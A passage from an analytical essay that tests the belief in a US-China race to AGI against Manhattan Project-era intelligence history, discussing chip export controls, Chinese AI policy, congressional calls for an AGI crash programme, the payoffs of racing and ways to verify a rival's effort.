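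China has much less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap in computing power available to each country's companies is smaller than these figures suggest, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell type, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. The White House has said that the company used banned chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

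In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its rules on selling China some chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The department had presumed it would refuse such sales, but would now judge each one separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. But in May the department's export control office reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere (BIS, 2026).

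Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 imposes licensing requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

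Longer gaps between releases could increase the measured lag. If each new Moonshot model is two months behind on the day it comes out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and releases are six months apart, the lag rises from two months to eight before the next model resets it, and averages five. If releases are a year apart, it rises to 14 months and averages eight. The national lag would grow by less because other Chinese developers would release models during some of the gaps. But a company with fewer chips might also launch each model further behind.

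Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of access, and it is too early to know whether the rule will cause one. The company was reportedly discussing Kimi K4, a larger model that would need more Nvidia chips. There are early signs of an effect. Data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, though rental prices can fall for other reasons.

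Chinese developers also face obstacles to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, according to one of The Business Times' sources, and the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry defended distillation and claimed that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too. It is unknown how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. If it has helped a lot, their closeness to the frontier depends partly on American models, and they would find it harder to take the lead than to stay near it.

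Private companies that rent chips in Thailand and compete with one another do not look like a crash programme. In 1942 Groves could demand scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else. A Chinese government determined to reach AGI first would probably pool the country's best chips, but there is no public sign of this. CAISI (2025) found instead that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the best in the country.

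American export controls are one reason Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so the shortage may not reflect a lack of effort. The Allies greatly overestimated German effort by judging it from German capacity. Judging Chinese effort from the supply of chips could lead to an underestimate, since a government may want to do far more than its supplies allow. A secret project could also exist alongside the companies, though it would compete with them for the same scarce hardware.

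### Whether Beijing wants AGI

Chinese policy documents are mostly about using AI. The State Council's national plan of 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which does not specifically mean building AGI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but no target for AGI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications. The five-year plan proposals also urge the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial use.

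Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the next month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The phrase is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. The Chinese texts do not make clear which meaning is intended, so a reader who already believes in a race can easily take the phrase as proof of a plan to build AGI.

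The heads of Chinese laboratories are much less ambiguous about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that its goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. These statements are good evidence of what the companies want, although both men also had investors and recruits to impress. They are weak evidence of the state's aims, because the state can support its companies for other reasons.

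Specialists disagree about how to read this evidence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that China was concentrating on putting existing AI to use while Silicon Valley fixated on AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET argue that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If they are right, someone who watches only Moonshot's and DeepSeek's large language models could miss part of the effort. But research on several routes, even with state support, is still much less than a crash programme.

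Chinese companies often give their models away, which is also some evidence against a race to AGI, because a government that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best models from its rivals. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* offers a commercial explanation, which is that a company without enough hardware to serve every customer can still gain influence if other people run its model. China could be publishing its second-best work to mislead its rivals, as American officials suspected Germany of doing in its physics journals, but this would be expensive because the published models are good enough to compete with what American companies sell.

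On the public evidence, the Chinese government wants to be a leading power in AI and wants the whole economy to use it. Some Chinese companies want AGI, and the state helps them. Chinese leaders may see AGI as a single prize and may have organised the country to win it, but nobody has published good evidence for this. Their aims could also change quickly, particularly if they came to believe the United States was racing.

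### What winning would bring

The part of the racing belief with the least evidence behind it concerns what AGI would do for the first country to have it. Nobody can estimate this the way physicists in 1942 could estimate how destructive an atomic bomb would be.

The argument that a lead could bring a lasting advantage starts from the speed of AI progress. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. If one country is L months ahead, its models can handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long, so a three-month lead gives a factor of 1.7 and an eight-month lead a factor of 4. The doubling time may shrink if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. If it fell to two months, the same leads would give factors of 2.8 and 16. A lead of a few months could therefore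 become a very large difference in ability, and scaling01 argues that whoever has superhuman programmers first gains "a gigantic strategic advantage".

That advantage may not last. If the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, it is still three months behind, however large the difference in ability becomes in the meantime. The lag grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, which a shortage of chips could cause. A shortage also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, so a country with seven times its rival's computing power might keep an advantage even if the rival trained the first AGI.

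So far followers have caught up with each generation of models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that in December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on a combined measure on which OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. Catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. But the leaders kept improving, and the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". Closed laboratories may also learn from the feedback of their many users, which could make them harder to catch. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term outcome as mainly economic, since revenue pays for the next round of investment. On that view, one cannot safely predict either that America will keep its lead permanently or that China will catch up.

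A country also has to turn a technical lead into power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The comparison is limited because AI already helps with AI research, whereas an atomic bomb could not help design a better one. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions spread new technologies through their whole economies, but did not always lead in inventing them. If AI follows that pattern, the adoption targets in AI Plus matter more than who trains the best model in a given month.

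Being ahead may also give less protection than "winning" suggests. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but it could still threaten a browser with more than 200 million users.

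## How belief in an AI race has met contrary evidence

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compared AI with the atomic bomb and the missile gap in *Are you really in a race?*, a 2022 essay for a general audience. His warning concerned people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Most of them oppose racing, but he feared that they would one day believe an unsafe opponent had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and would then campaign for a crash programme. At the Manhattan Project's peak rate of spending, 0.4 per cent of national income, such a programme would have cost the United States about $84 billion a year.

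### Belfield's lessons and his critics

Belfield concluded that nobody should start or join a crash programme without being highly confident that a rival has one. He also thought people should be careful when officials insist on secrecy, which he believed had kept both earlier scares alive. Finally, he argued that scientists should not give up their power easily, because such programmes need their support and labour.

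A reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, though for a mistaken goal. Belfield replied that scientists have two chances to use that power differently. They can refuse to campaign for a programme when their only reason is that it seems inevitable, and they can leave once its purpose has gone, as Rotblat did. He cited the hydrogen bomb as a missed chance, because Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bethe opposed it in 1949, lost the argument and still took part.

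The atmosphere at RAND in the late 1950s also seemed familiar to Belfield. Ellsberg recalled working seventy-hour weeks to save the world, and not joining the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield had heard people who work on AI risk say the same about pensions. The similarity is a reason for them to check their beliefs, but it is not evidence that they are wrong, because people facing a real emergency would behave the same way.

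Another reader thought Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1939 it was possible that a murderous dictatorship would get the bomb first, the reader argued, so American leaders chose correctly given what they knew. Belfield largely agreed. He had already written in the essay that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", and he called the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of about 1957 to 1959 defensible. His point was that accurate information did not stop the build-up when it came in 1944 and 1961. That argument is stronger for 1961 than for 1944, when the United States was still at war with Japan.

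The essay also drew criticism for concentrating on two false alarms and mentioning only in passing the opposite mistake, the American failure to expect a Soviet bomb in 1949. Belfield accepted this. He wanted to give a machine-learning researcher two stories memorable enough to prompt a check. He had not tried to find out which mistake is more common, so the essay shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

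One of his minor examples bears more directly on contrary evidence. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders had public and accurate evidence that the Americans were not racing, but they assumed the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

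In March 1961, by contrast, President Kennedy cancelled a project to build nuclear-powered aircraft after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, although a leading supporter in Congress had believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Governments can therefore stop such programmes, but Kennedy's stated reason was that this one had little prospect of success, so he did not need to decide whether the Soviet Union had a rival project.

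Belfield needs a stronger argument for demanding high confidence that a rival exists. If losing a race would be 100 times as bad as the cost of racing, a 1 per cent chance of a rival justifies continuing, as long as racing does no other harm. Waiting until one is 90 per cent sure would be justified only if racing brought an 89 per cent chance of a disaster as bad as losing, or a 44 per cent chance if winning would avert only half of the harm from losing. The lesson is easier to defend as advice to investigate before racing, because an investigation costs far less than a crash programme.

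### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission considered the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

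The report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. In 793 pages it mentioned AGI only a few times, always in connection with the recommendation. The commissioners documented China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions, but a country can want both without trying to build AGI. They also made elementary mistakes, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it was unclear what the project was supposed to build.

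Critics soon compared the report to the missile gap. Others answered that someone can get technical details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and that the 2017 Chinese plan the critics had cited is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. Commissioners trying to persuade Congress would probably have printed good evidence of such a programme if they had been free to. Its absence makes the programme only somewhat less likely, because the best evidence might have been secret.

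Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, explained his reasoning to Axios (2025) eleven weeks later. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and that they "shouldn't rely on the intelligence community" to tell them China was further ahead than they thought. This is a reasonable guard against underestimating a rival, since Bollfrass found underestimates of nuclear programmes far more common than overestimates. But someone who expects the agencies to miss a Chinese lead will not be reassured when they report that China isn't ahead.

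Kuiken also had a reason that did not depend on a Chinese crash programme. He said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI, and that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. Intelligence reports could do little to undermine this reason, or the purpose that Oppenheimer gave Robert Wilson for finishing the bomb.

The proposal made little immediate progress because Congress was occupied with the budget. The commission soon had other priorities. In November 2025 it urged Congress to fund a large programme in quantum technology (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to a retelling of a Reuters story by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, 2026). The commission's *2026 Annual Report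 to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's use of data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models.

In 1957 Air Force intelligence, which had just lost an argument about the facts, kept its forecast of 500 but changed bombers to missiles. The commission also changed its subject, but nobody had disproved its claim about AGI, and the commission takes up new subjects every year. In August 2026, 21 months after the commission recommended a crash programme, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner asked for better evidence. Their *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require an official report on China's strength in AI.

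### DeepSeek's model of January 2025

People who doubted the race believed that China was too far behind to matter. In 2022 Belfield praised research on how thoroughly the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, because it countered talk of a race. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission, describes R1 as a sign that Chinese laboratories could approach the frontier despite American export controls.

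R1 was good evidence that China was close, and it should have changed the minds of people who thought China was years behind. It was much weaker evidence of an all-out national effort, because a private company had built it with limited computing power and then published it.

At least one sceptic drew this distinction before R1's full release. When DeepSeek previewed the model in November 2024, a participant in the online argument over the commission's report wrote that China was "not so far behind", but still doubted that it was racing. He thought China might start racing if American leaders announced a race of their own.

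Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair at the time, told Axios that the timing of the DeepSeek news was "really quite helpful" because the government was considering tighter export controls. His reasoning may have been sound, since controls can slow a rival without stopping it. But if R1 had been poor, supporters could have presented that as proof that the controls were working, and a result isn't evidence for controls if the opposite result would also count in their favour.

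DeepSeek's next major model was a clearer test. On 2 April 2026 the commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported rumours that V4 could outperform the leading American models, and predicted that DeepSeek had probably trained it on their answers. Later that month CAISI, the American government's testing centre, estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind those models. The rumour was wrong, so its readers should have become a little more doubtful of similar rumours.

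### Chinese plans and their American readers

China's policy documents of 2025 and 2026 emphasised applying AI throughout the economy, and some American specialists took them largely at face value. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) said that shortages and official policy had led Chinese developers to race along other lines of progress. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told the House of Representatives' committee on China that the country was "pursuing a different approach to AI".

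The commission's own staff came to a similar view. In March 2026, sixteen months after Helberg's remark, Luong wrote that American laboratories were betting on ever more capable models, while China had focused on open models and rapid adoption. She took the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI to mean broadly capable AI, and wrote that official goals centred on matters such as factory productivity. She left open whether China preferred this strategy or had adopted it for lack of chips. The difference matters because a preference might last, but if chips were the constraint, China could change its strategy as soon as it had enough of them.

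This is the best example of an American institution changing its account of what China wants, though the institution was no less worried afterward. Luong warned that the United States could lose the world's users and the power to set technical standards, and that export controls would not stop China from gathering valuable data in its factories. The institution still saw a rivalry, but over the adoption of AI rather than AGI. This new account weakened the case for its old recommendation, a Manhattan Project for AGI, because such a project would be a poor response to the danger Luong described.

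In November 2026 the House committee that had heard Chan published its own investigation. It concluded that Beijing wanted "control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The committee was describing a wish for independence from foreign suppliers, which China's published plans also express. This is compatible with Chan's testimony, since a country can want its own chips and models without trying to be first to AGI.

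In a joint report three days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners treated China's free models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. A sceptic can cite the same models as evidence against a race to AGI. Both readings can be correct, because a strategy for winning customers is different from a strategy for reaching AGI. The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models. Copied models can still threaten American security, but heavy reliance on copying is evidence against the claim that China will reach AGI first.

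### President Trump's remarks in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 Donald Trump said in a television interview that the United States was "leading the AI race right now by a lot" (Rev, *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview*, 2025). He wanted to hurry to keep that lead, whereas the scientists of 1942 had wanted to hurry because they thought Germany was ahead.

On 13 September 2026, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader who knows that its nearest competitor is far behind takes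 full precautions. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from a large lead, which makes sense only if he thought precautions would soon erase that lead.

Eleven days later, Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But after the meeting, the US government announced talks with China about AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

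By November his tone had softened. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview broadcast on 8 November, as long as regulations did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) notes that his party had just lost both houses of Congress. That gave him a domestic reason to sound more flexible, so new evidence about China is unlikely to have caused the change.

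In the same interview, Trump wrongly said that China had no such restrictions. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. The mistake matters to his argument because American rules look like a greater disadvantage if China has none. His condition about second place is also easier to meet than it sounds. If the American lead is between three and eight months, a safety rule that delayed American companies by one month would still leave them ahead, even if China did not slow down.

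On 19 November, at talks in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Xi's words were at least some evidence against the idea that China wanted AI left unregulated, but they were weak evidence of restraint, because a leader who intended to race could say the same thing without giving anything up.

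American chip policy did not follow one consistent belief either. In January 2026 the government made it easier to sell China some powerful chips. But it moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips abroad only days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) points out. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over such controls and enforcing them firmly, and expect something in between. A government certain that the first country to AGI would win everything would have little reason to sell its rival chips. Either American officials were less certain than the president's speeches suggested, or commercial interests sometimes mattered more to them.

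### The companies' version of the argument

AI companies make a similar argument about one another. A developer that considers its work dangerous may reason that a less careful competitor will do the same work anyway, so it is safer to stay ahead. One reader of Belfield's essay concluded that laboratories should stop excusing their research by assuming that others are closer to AGI, and Belfield agreed.

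In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy to pause, whatever other companies did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

That reasoning depends on what competitors would do, and some evidence on this arrived in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. They gave up nothing by agreeing, so it was weak evidence that they would stop, but it still counted against the assumption that competitors would refuse to slow down under any circumstances. In November, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. This was consistent with its argument, since Amodei had called for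 the whole industry to slow down and the industry had not. But a company that argues this way could always find some competitor still at work, unless it states in advance which competitors would have to slow down for it to do the same.

The companies gave one another as the reason not to stop alone, so evidence about China has little effect on this argument. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and it would face nearly the same pressure if every Chinese laboratory closed. A law that slowed all the American companies equally would relieve that pressure, but when reporters asked Trump about a slowdown, he gave China as the reason not to impose one. Proof that China was not racing would undermine his reason, but it would help the companies only if the government then acted.

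The history of the atomic bomb is some evidence against the claim that a rival will always build a technology anyway. Belfield points out that Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all saw how much a bomb would cost, and none ran a serious programme of its own during the war. Even the United States hesitated until British scientists pressed it to act. He thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about ten years. That estimate may be too high, because the Soviet Union needed only four years once it started in earnest, though American secrets helped it.

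### What would change each side's mind

Believers in an AI race and sceptics should both be able to name evidence that would make them less sure, and should become less sure when it arrives. In 2022 Belfield suggested that signs of a secret Chinese crash programme might include leading researchers ceasing to publish, or computing power and government money flowing into one project. Since then most leading Chinese laboratories have published details of their models, and no such project has come to light. This evidence favours the sceptics so far, but they overestimated the American lead. DeepSeek showed that an American advantage in chips did not keep China years behind.

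Believers in a race were right that China could come close, but those who said it was running an all-out race to AGI have not produced the evidence. Kuiken's advice to expect surprises would have served a forecaster well in January 2025. But neither he nor Helberg seems to have said publicly what would persuade him that China was not racing.

Both sides are also tempted to judge Chinese statements by whether they suit their view. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want AGI, while the state's plans are mostly about applications. A believer can dismiss the plans as a disguise, and a sceptic can dismiss the executives as salesmen. Chan avoided this by mentioning the companies' talk of AGI in the same passage where he described China's approach as different. The critic who wrote the best-known response to the commission's report also conceded that the 2017 plan was not the best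 guide to Chinese intentions, and said he would look for more evidence.

### When a rival's racing is a reason to race

Even proof that China was racing would not settle what the United States should do. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation in which racing is the best move, even for a selfish player. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for draughts, so their chess wins them nothing. She also compares AI developers to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. The cities don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing another city pull is a poor reason to pull harder.

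A simple example shows how this can be true. Suppose a rival is certain to race, a catastrophe would cost each country 100, losing the race would cost 20, and winning would cost nothing. If the first country holds back, there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival causes a catastrophe, and otherwise the rival wins. The expected loss from holding back is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

If the first country races too, it wins half the time when there is no catastrophe, but haste raises the chance of a catastrophe to 30 per cent. The expected loss from racing is then

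0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 37

So it should hold back, even though the rival is racing and will probably win. Racing is the better choice only if it keeps the total risk of catastrophe below 20 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and people who favour racing would dispute two of them. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe would raise the harm of losing from 20 to 100, and racing would then be better unless it was certain to end in catastrophe. That view is more plausible if AI soon begins to improve itself so quickly that the country that gets there first gains a permanent lead. Others, including companies that describe themselves as careful, would say that they lower the risk of catastrophe by taking part, because they might win instead of someone reckless. Whether they do depends on how careful they would remain under pressure, and evidence about the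 rival cannot show that.

Grace's distinction also affects whether an agreement is worth seeking. People who assume a rival is racing because its interests require it will expect any offer to slow down together to fail. Such an offer has a better chance if the rival is racing because it misjudges its interests or thinks the other side will never stop.

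## Ways to check whether a race is real

In the summer of 1943 American leaders knew little more about German atomic work than they had a year earlier. By the end of 1944 they had the essential answer, which was that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Allied advance was the main reason, since the Americans could not read the letters in Strasbourg while the Germans held the city. But the army had also changed who collected the evidence, who judged it and who heard the result. Several of those changes have counterparts in how governments study AI in China, or could study it.

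### One office for atomic intelligence

At first scientists and spies looked for the German project separately. The scientists knew what to look for but had no training in finding it. Late in 1942 the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf proposed that Weisskopf travel to Zurich and kidnap Heisenberg, but the military turned them down. The intelligence agencies had trained agents, but few of these agents would have recognised important physics, and teaching them would have revealed the secret of the American bomb to more people. The agencies also distrusted one another. According to Houghton, army intelligence officers more than once denounced OSS agents to the FBI.

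In September 1943 General Marshall asked Groves to take over all foreign intelligence about atomic energy, and the army, navy and OSS agreed to pass him whatever they found. Groves won the OSS's help partly by visiting its director, William Donovan, who said no other general had ever come to his office.

Groves's staff could now check different kinds of evidence against each other, such as a letter from Switzerland and a photograph of a mine. Robert Oppenheimer gave Furman a list of Germany's leading atomic scientists and advised him to track purchases of graphite, beryllium and heavy water as well as uranium. In London, Horace Calvert's team estimated uranium ore production at German-held mines by measuring the piles outside them in aerial photographs taken on different days. The team also listed the refineries, physics laboratories, pump makers and power plants in Axis countries, and removed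 a site only after showing it did no atomic work. A list like this makes a negative finding much stronger because it records where people have looked.

The office continued to report to senior leaders through few intermediaries. In March 1944 staff officers proposed putting all scientific and technical intelligence under a single new command, but Marshall and Stimson left the Alsos Mission independent. That June, Eisenhower's headquarters set up a committee to rank requests for technical intelligence. Pash got himself, Calvert and Goudsmit onto the committee, then persuaded General Smith to exclude atomic matters from its work. This saved time, but it also removed people who might later have asked whether the search was still worthwhile.

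The greater drawback was that Groves ran both the bomb project and the intelligence work that could show the project had lost its original purpose. The Military Policy Committee was supposed to supervise him, but he had persuaded Stimson to make it smaller than planned, and it met in his office. He recalled that its business became "a question of approval and of discussion rather than of decision".

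There is no sign that Groves hid or softened the news from Strasbourg. Bush heard it directly from Goudsmit, and Groves wrote to General Bissell that Germany was behind. The conflict of interest probably mattered more afterward, when Groves's office decided who would learn of the finding and nobody outside the office had the job of working out what the finding meant for the bomb.

CAISI, which tests Chinese models for the American government, has a milder version of this problem. It belongs to the department that writes the chip export rules, and officials there could use a large gap between American and Chinese models as proof that the controls work, or a small one as a reason to tighten them. But Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute can test the same models, whereas nobody could check Goudsmit's reading of the letters without permission from Groves.

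### Pash and Goudsmit

In mid-1943, John Lansdale, Groves's security chief, thought of sending a scientific mission to Europe. To hide its interest in atomic research, the army told the mission to investigate every kind of enemy research. Army intelligence named the mission Alsos, the Greek word for "grove". Groves was horrified, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

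The mission began badly. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Pash's only guidance was to "play it by ear" and not step on anyone's toes. He landed in Italy in December 1943 with four scientists and waited for an advance on Rome that did not come. James Fisk, one of the four, later complained that Pash did not understand the science, showed off his letters of introduction and took risks where there was little to learn. Some of the others also wanted a scientist in command.

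Colonel C. P. Nicholas, who supervised the mission for army intelligence, nearly replaced Pash but kept him and created the post of scientific chief. The chief would choose and rank the targets and judge how reliable each source was, while Pash would get the scientists to the targets. Pash had proposed much the same arrangement himself, possibly because he had heard about the complaints.

The fall of Rome showed why the mission needed a scientist as well as Pash. He entered the city on 5 June 1944, while Germans still held its northern half, found the physicist Edoardo Amaldi at home and took control of the laboratories. But he had no scientist with him, and the mission could not get one there for two weeks. By the time he reached Strasbourg, he could secure the papers and wait for a scientist to read them.

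Goudsmit suited the post unusually well. He was born in the Netherlands, spoke German and French, and personally knew most of the physicists he was looking for. He had spent the war working on radar, so he could not betray the bomb project if the Germans caught him, which was useful to Groves. Working on radar also meant that his career did not depend on the bomb, although nobody seems to have chosen him for that reason. He was also unlikely to play down a German threat out of sympathy, since the Germans had murdered his parents.

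Because Goudsmit had not worked on the American bomb project, he might have missed a clue that only someone from Los Alamos or Hanford would have recognised. Furman, who was with him in Strasbourg, knew more about the American work but was an engineer, not a physicist.

Goudsmit wrote in his final report that the soldiers had never questioned the scientists' judgement of a target's importance. He also gave Bush his conclusion in person, so Bush could question the man who had read the letters. Being able to question the people who test AI models would help officials too. An official who reads that a Chinese model is eight months behind can't tell from that number that another set of tests would put the gap at three months. The person who ran the tests could explain why in a few minutes.

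### Furman's plan to close the mission

On 5 September 1944 Furman wrote to Groves that "as soon as it is indicated that there has been no German ...", he would close the atomic part of the mission "at the proper time" and send its people home. This is the closest the wartime record comes to a rule about what should follow a negative finding.

The condition was met three months later, but the army enlarged the mission instead. Alsos had 114 members when the war in Europe ended, and the army disbanded it only on 15 October 1945. There were good reasons to go on, including the missing uranium and the wish to keep German scientists from the Soviet Union. But Furman's plan could lapse without anyone rejecting it, because it set no date for a decision, named nobody to make it and did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

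The plan also covered only the search for a German bomb, and no one had written down what a negative finding would mean for the American one. In 1942 Stimson could have asked what the government should do if Germany turned out to have no programme. He might well have answered that it should finish the bomb for use against Japan. But officials would then have had to make that case when the negative finding came, whereas in fact the work just continued.

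Scientists had no independent way to raise the question either. Security officers told Rotblat to keep his reasons for leaving to himself, and Szilard's petition had to pass through Groves's office. After the war, Daniel Ellsberg's father, a factory designer, left the hydrogen bomb programme and also kept his reason secret, as Belfield mentions in a reply to a reader of *Are you really in a race?*. Ellsberg thought his father was the only person to leave the programme.

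People who work on AI can speak more freely. They can resign in public, and a 2025 California law protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But that law covers the dangers of a company's own systems, so it might not help an employee who learned that a feared Chinese project did not exist. A government crash programme would also probably bring back secrecy rules much like Groves's.

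### Following people, chips and power

Belfield listed signs of a crash programme to look for in people, money and computing power, and he also suggested spying on officials and researchers. Groves's staff used most of these methods, though they tracked uranium rather than computing power.

Tracking people was easier in 1944, when Calvert's office looked for up to 50 German scientists. Thousands of people in China could contribute to a large AI project, but AI researchers publish often and change employers openly, so a sudden silence among the best of them would stand out. Belfield also cited research by CSET, the Georgetown centre, showing that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and generally did. A large and sudden return to China would be worth investigating.

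Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium ore. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, called for advanced American chips to be able to report their location after export. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, because its reply would arrive at least 30 milliseconds after a server in Singapore sent the message.

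This would help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't show who is using the chip. Moonshot can rent chips in Thailand, and their reported location would be correct. The method also misses chips that Chinese companies make themselves. A complete count would therefore need records from companies that rent out computing power and estimates of Chinese chip production.

Electricity is a poorer guide than it was in Bush's day. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and that each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second but does useful work only 40 per cent of the time. Finishing in 100 days would take

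10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 290,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts. China uses more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so the run would take about 0.04 per cent of the country's electricity. A plant like Oak Ridge at its height would have taken about 3 per cent of Germany's electricity, and Bush had still been unable to find one by looking at power stations. Satellite images can show a 400-megawatt data centre with its cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are computing.

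### Why software is harder to inspect than uranium plants

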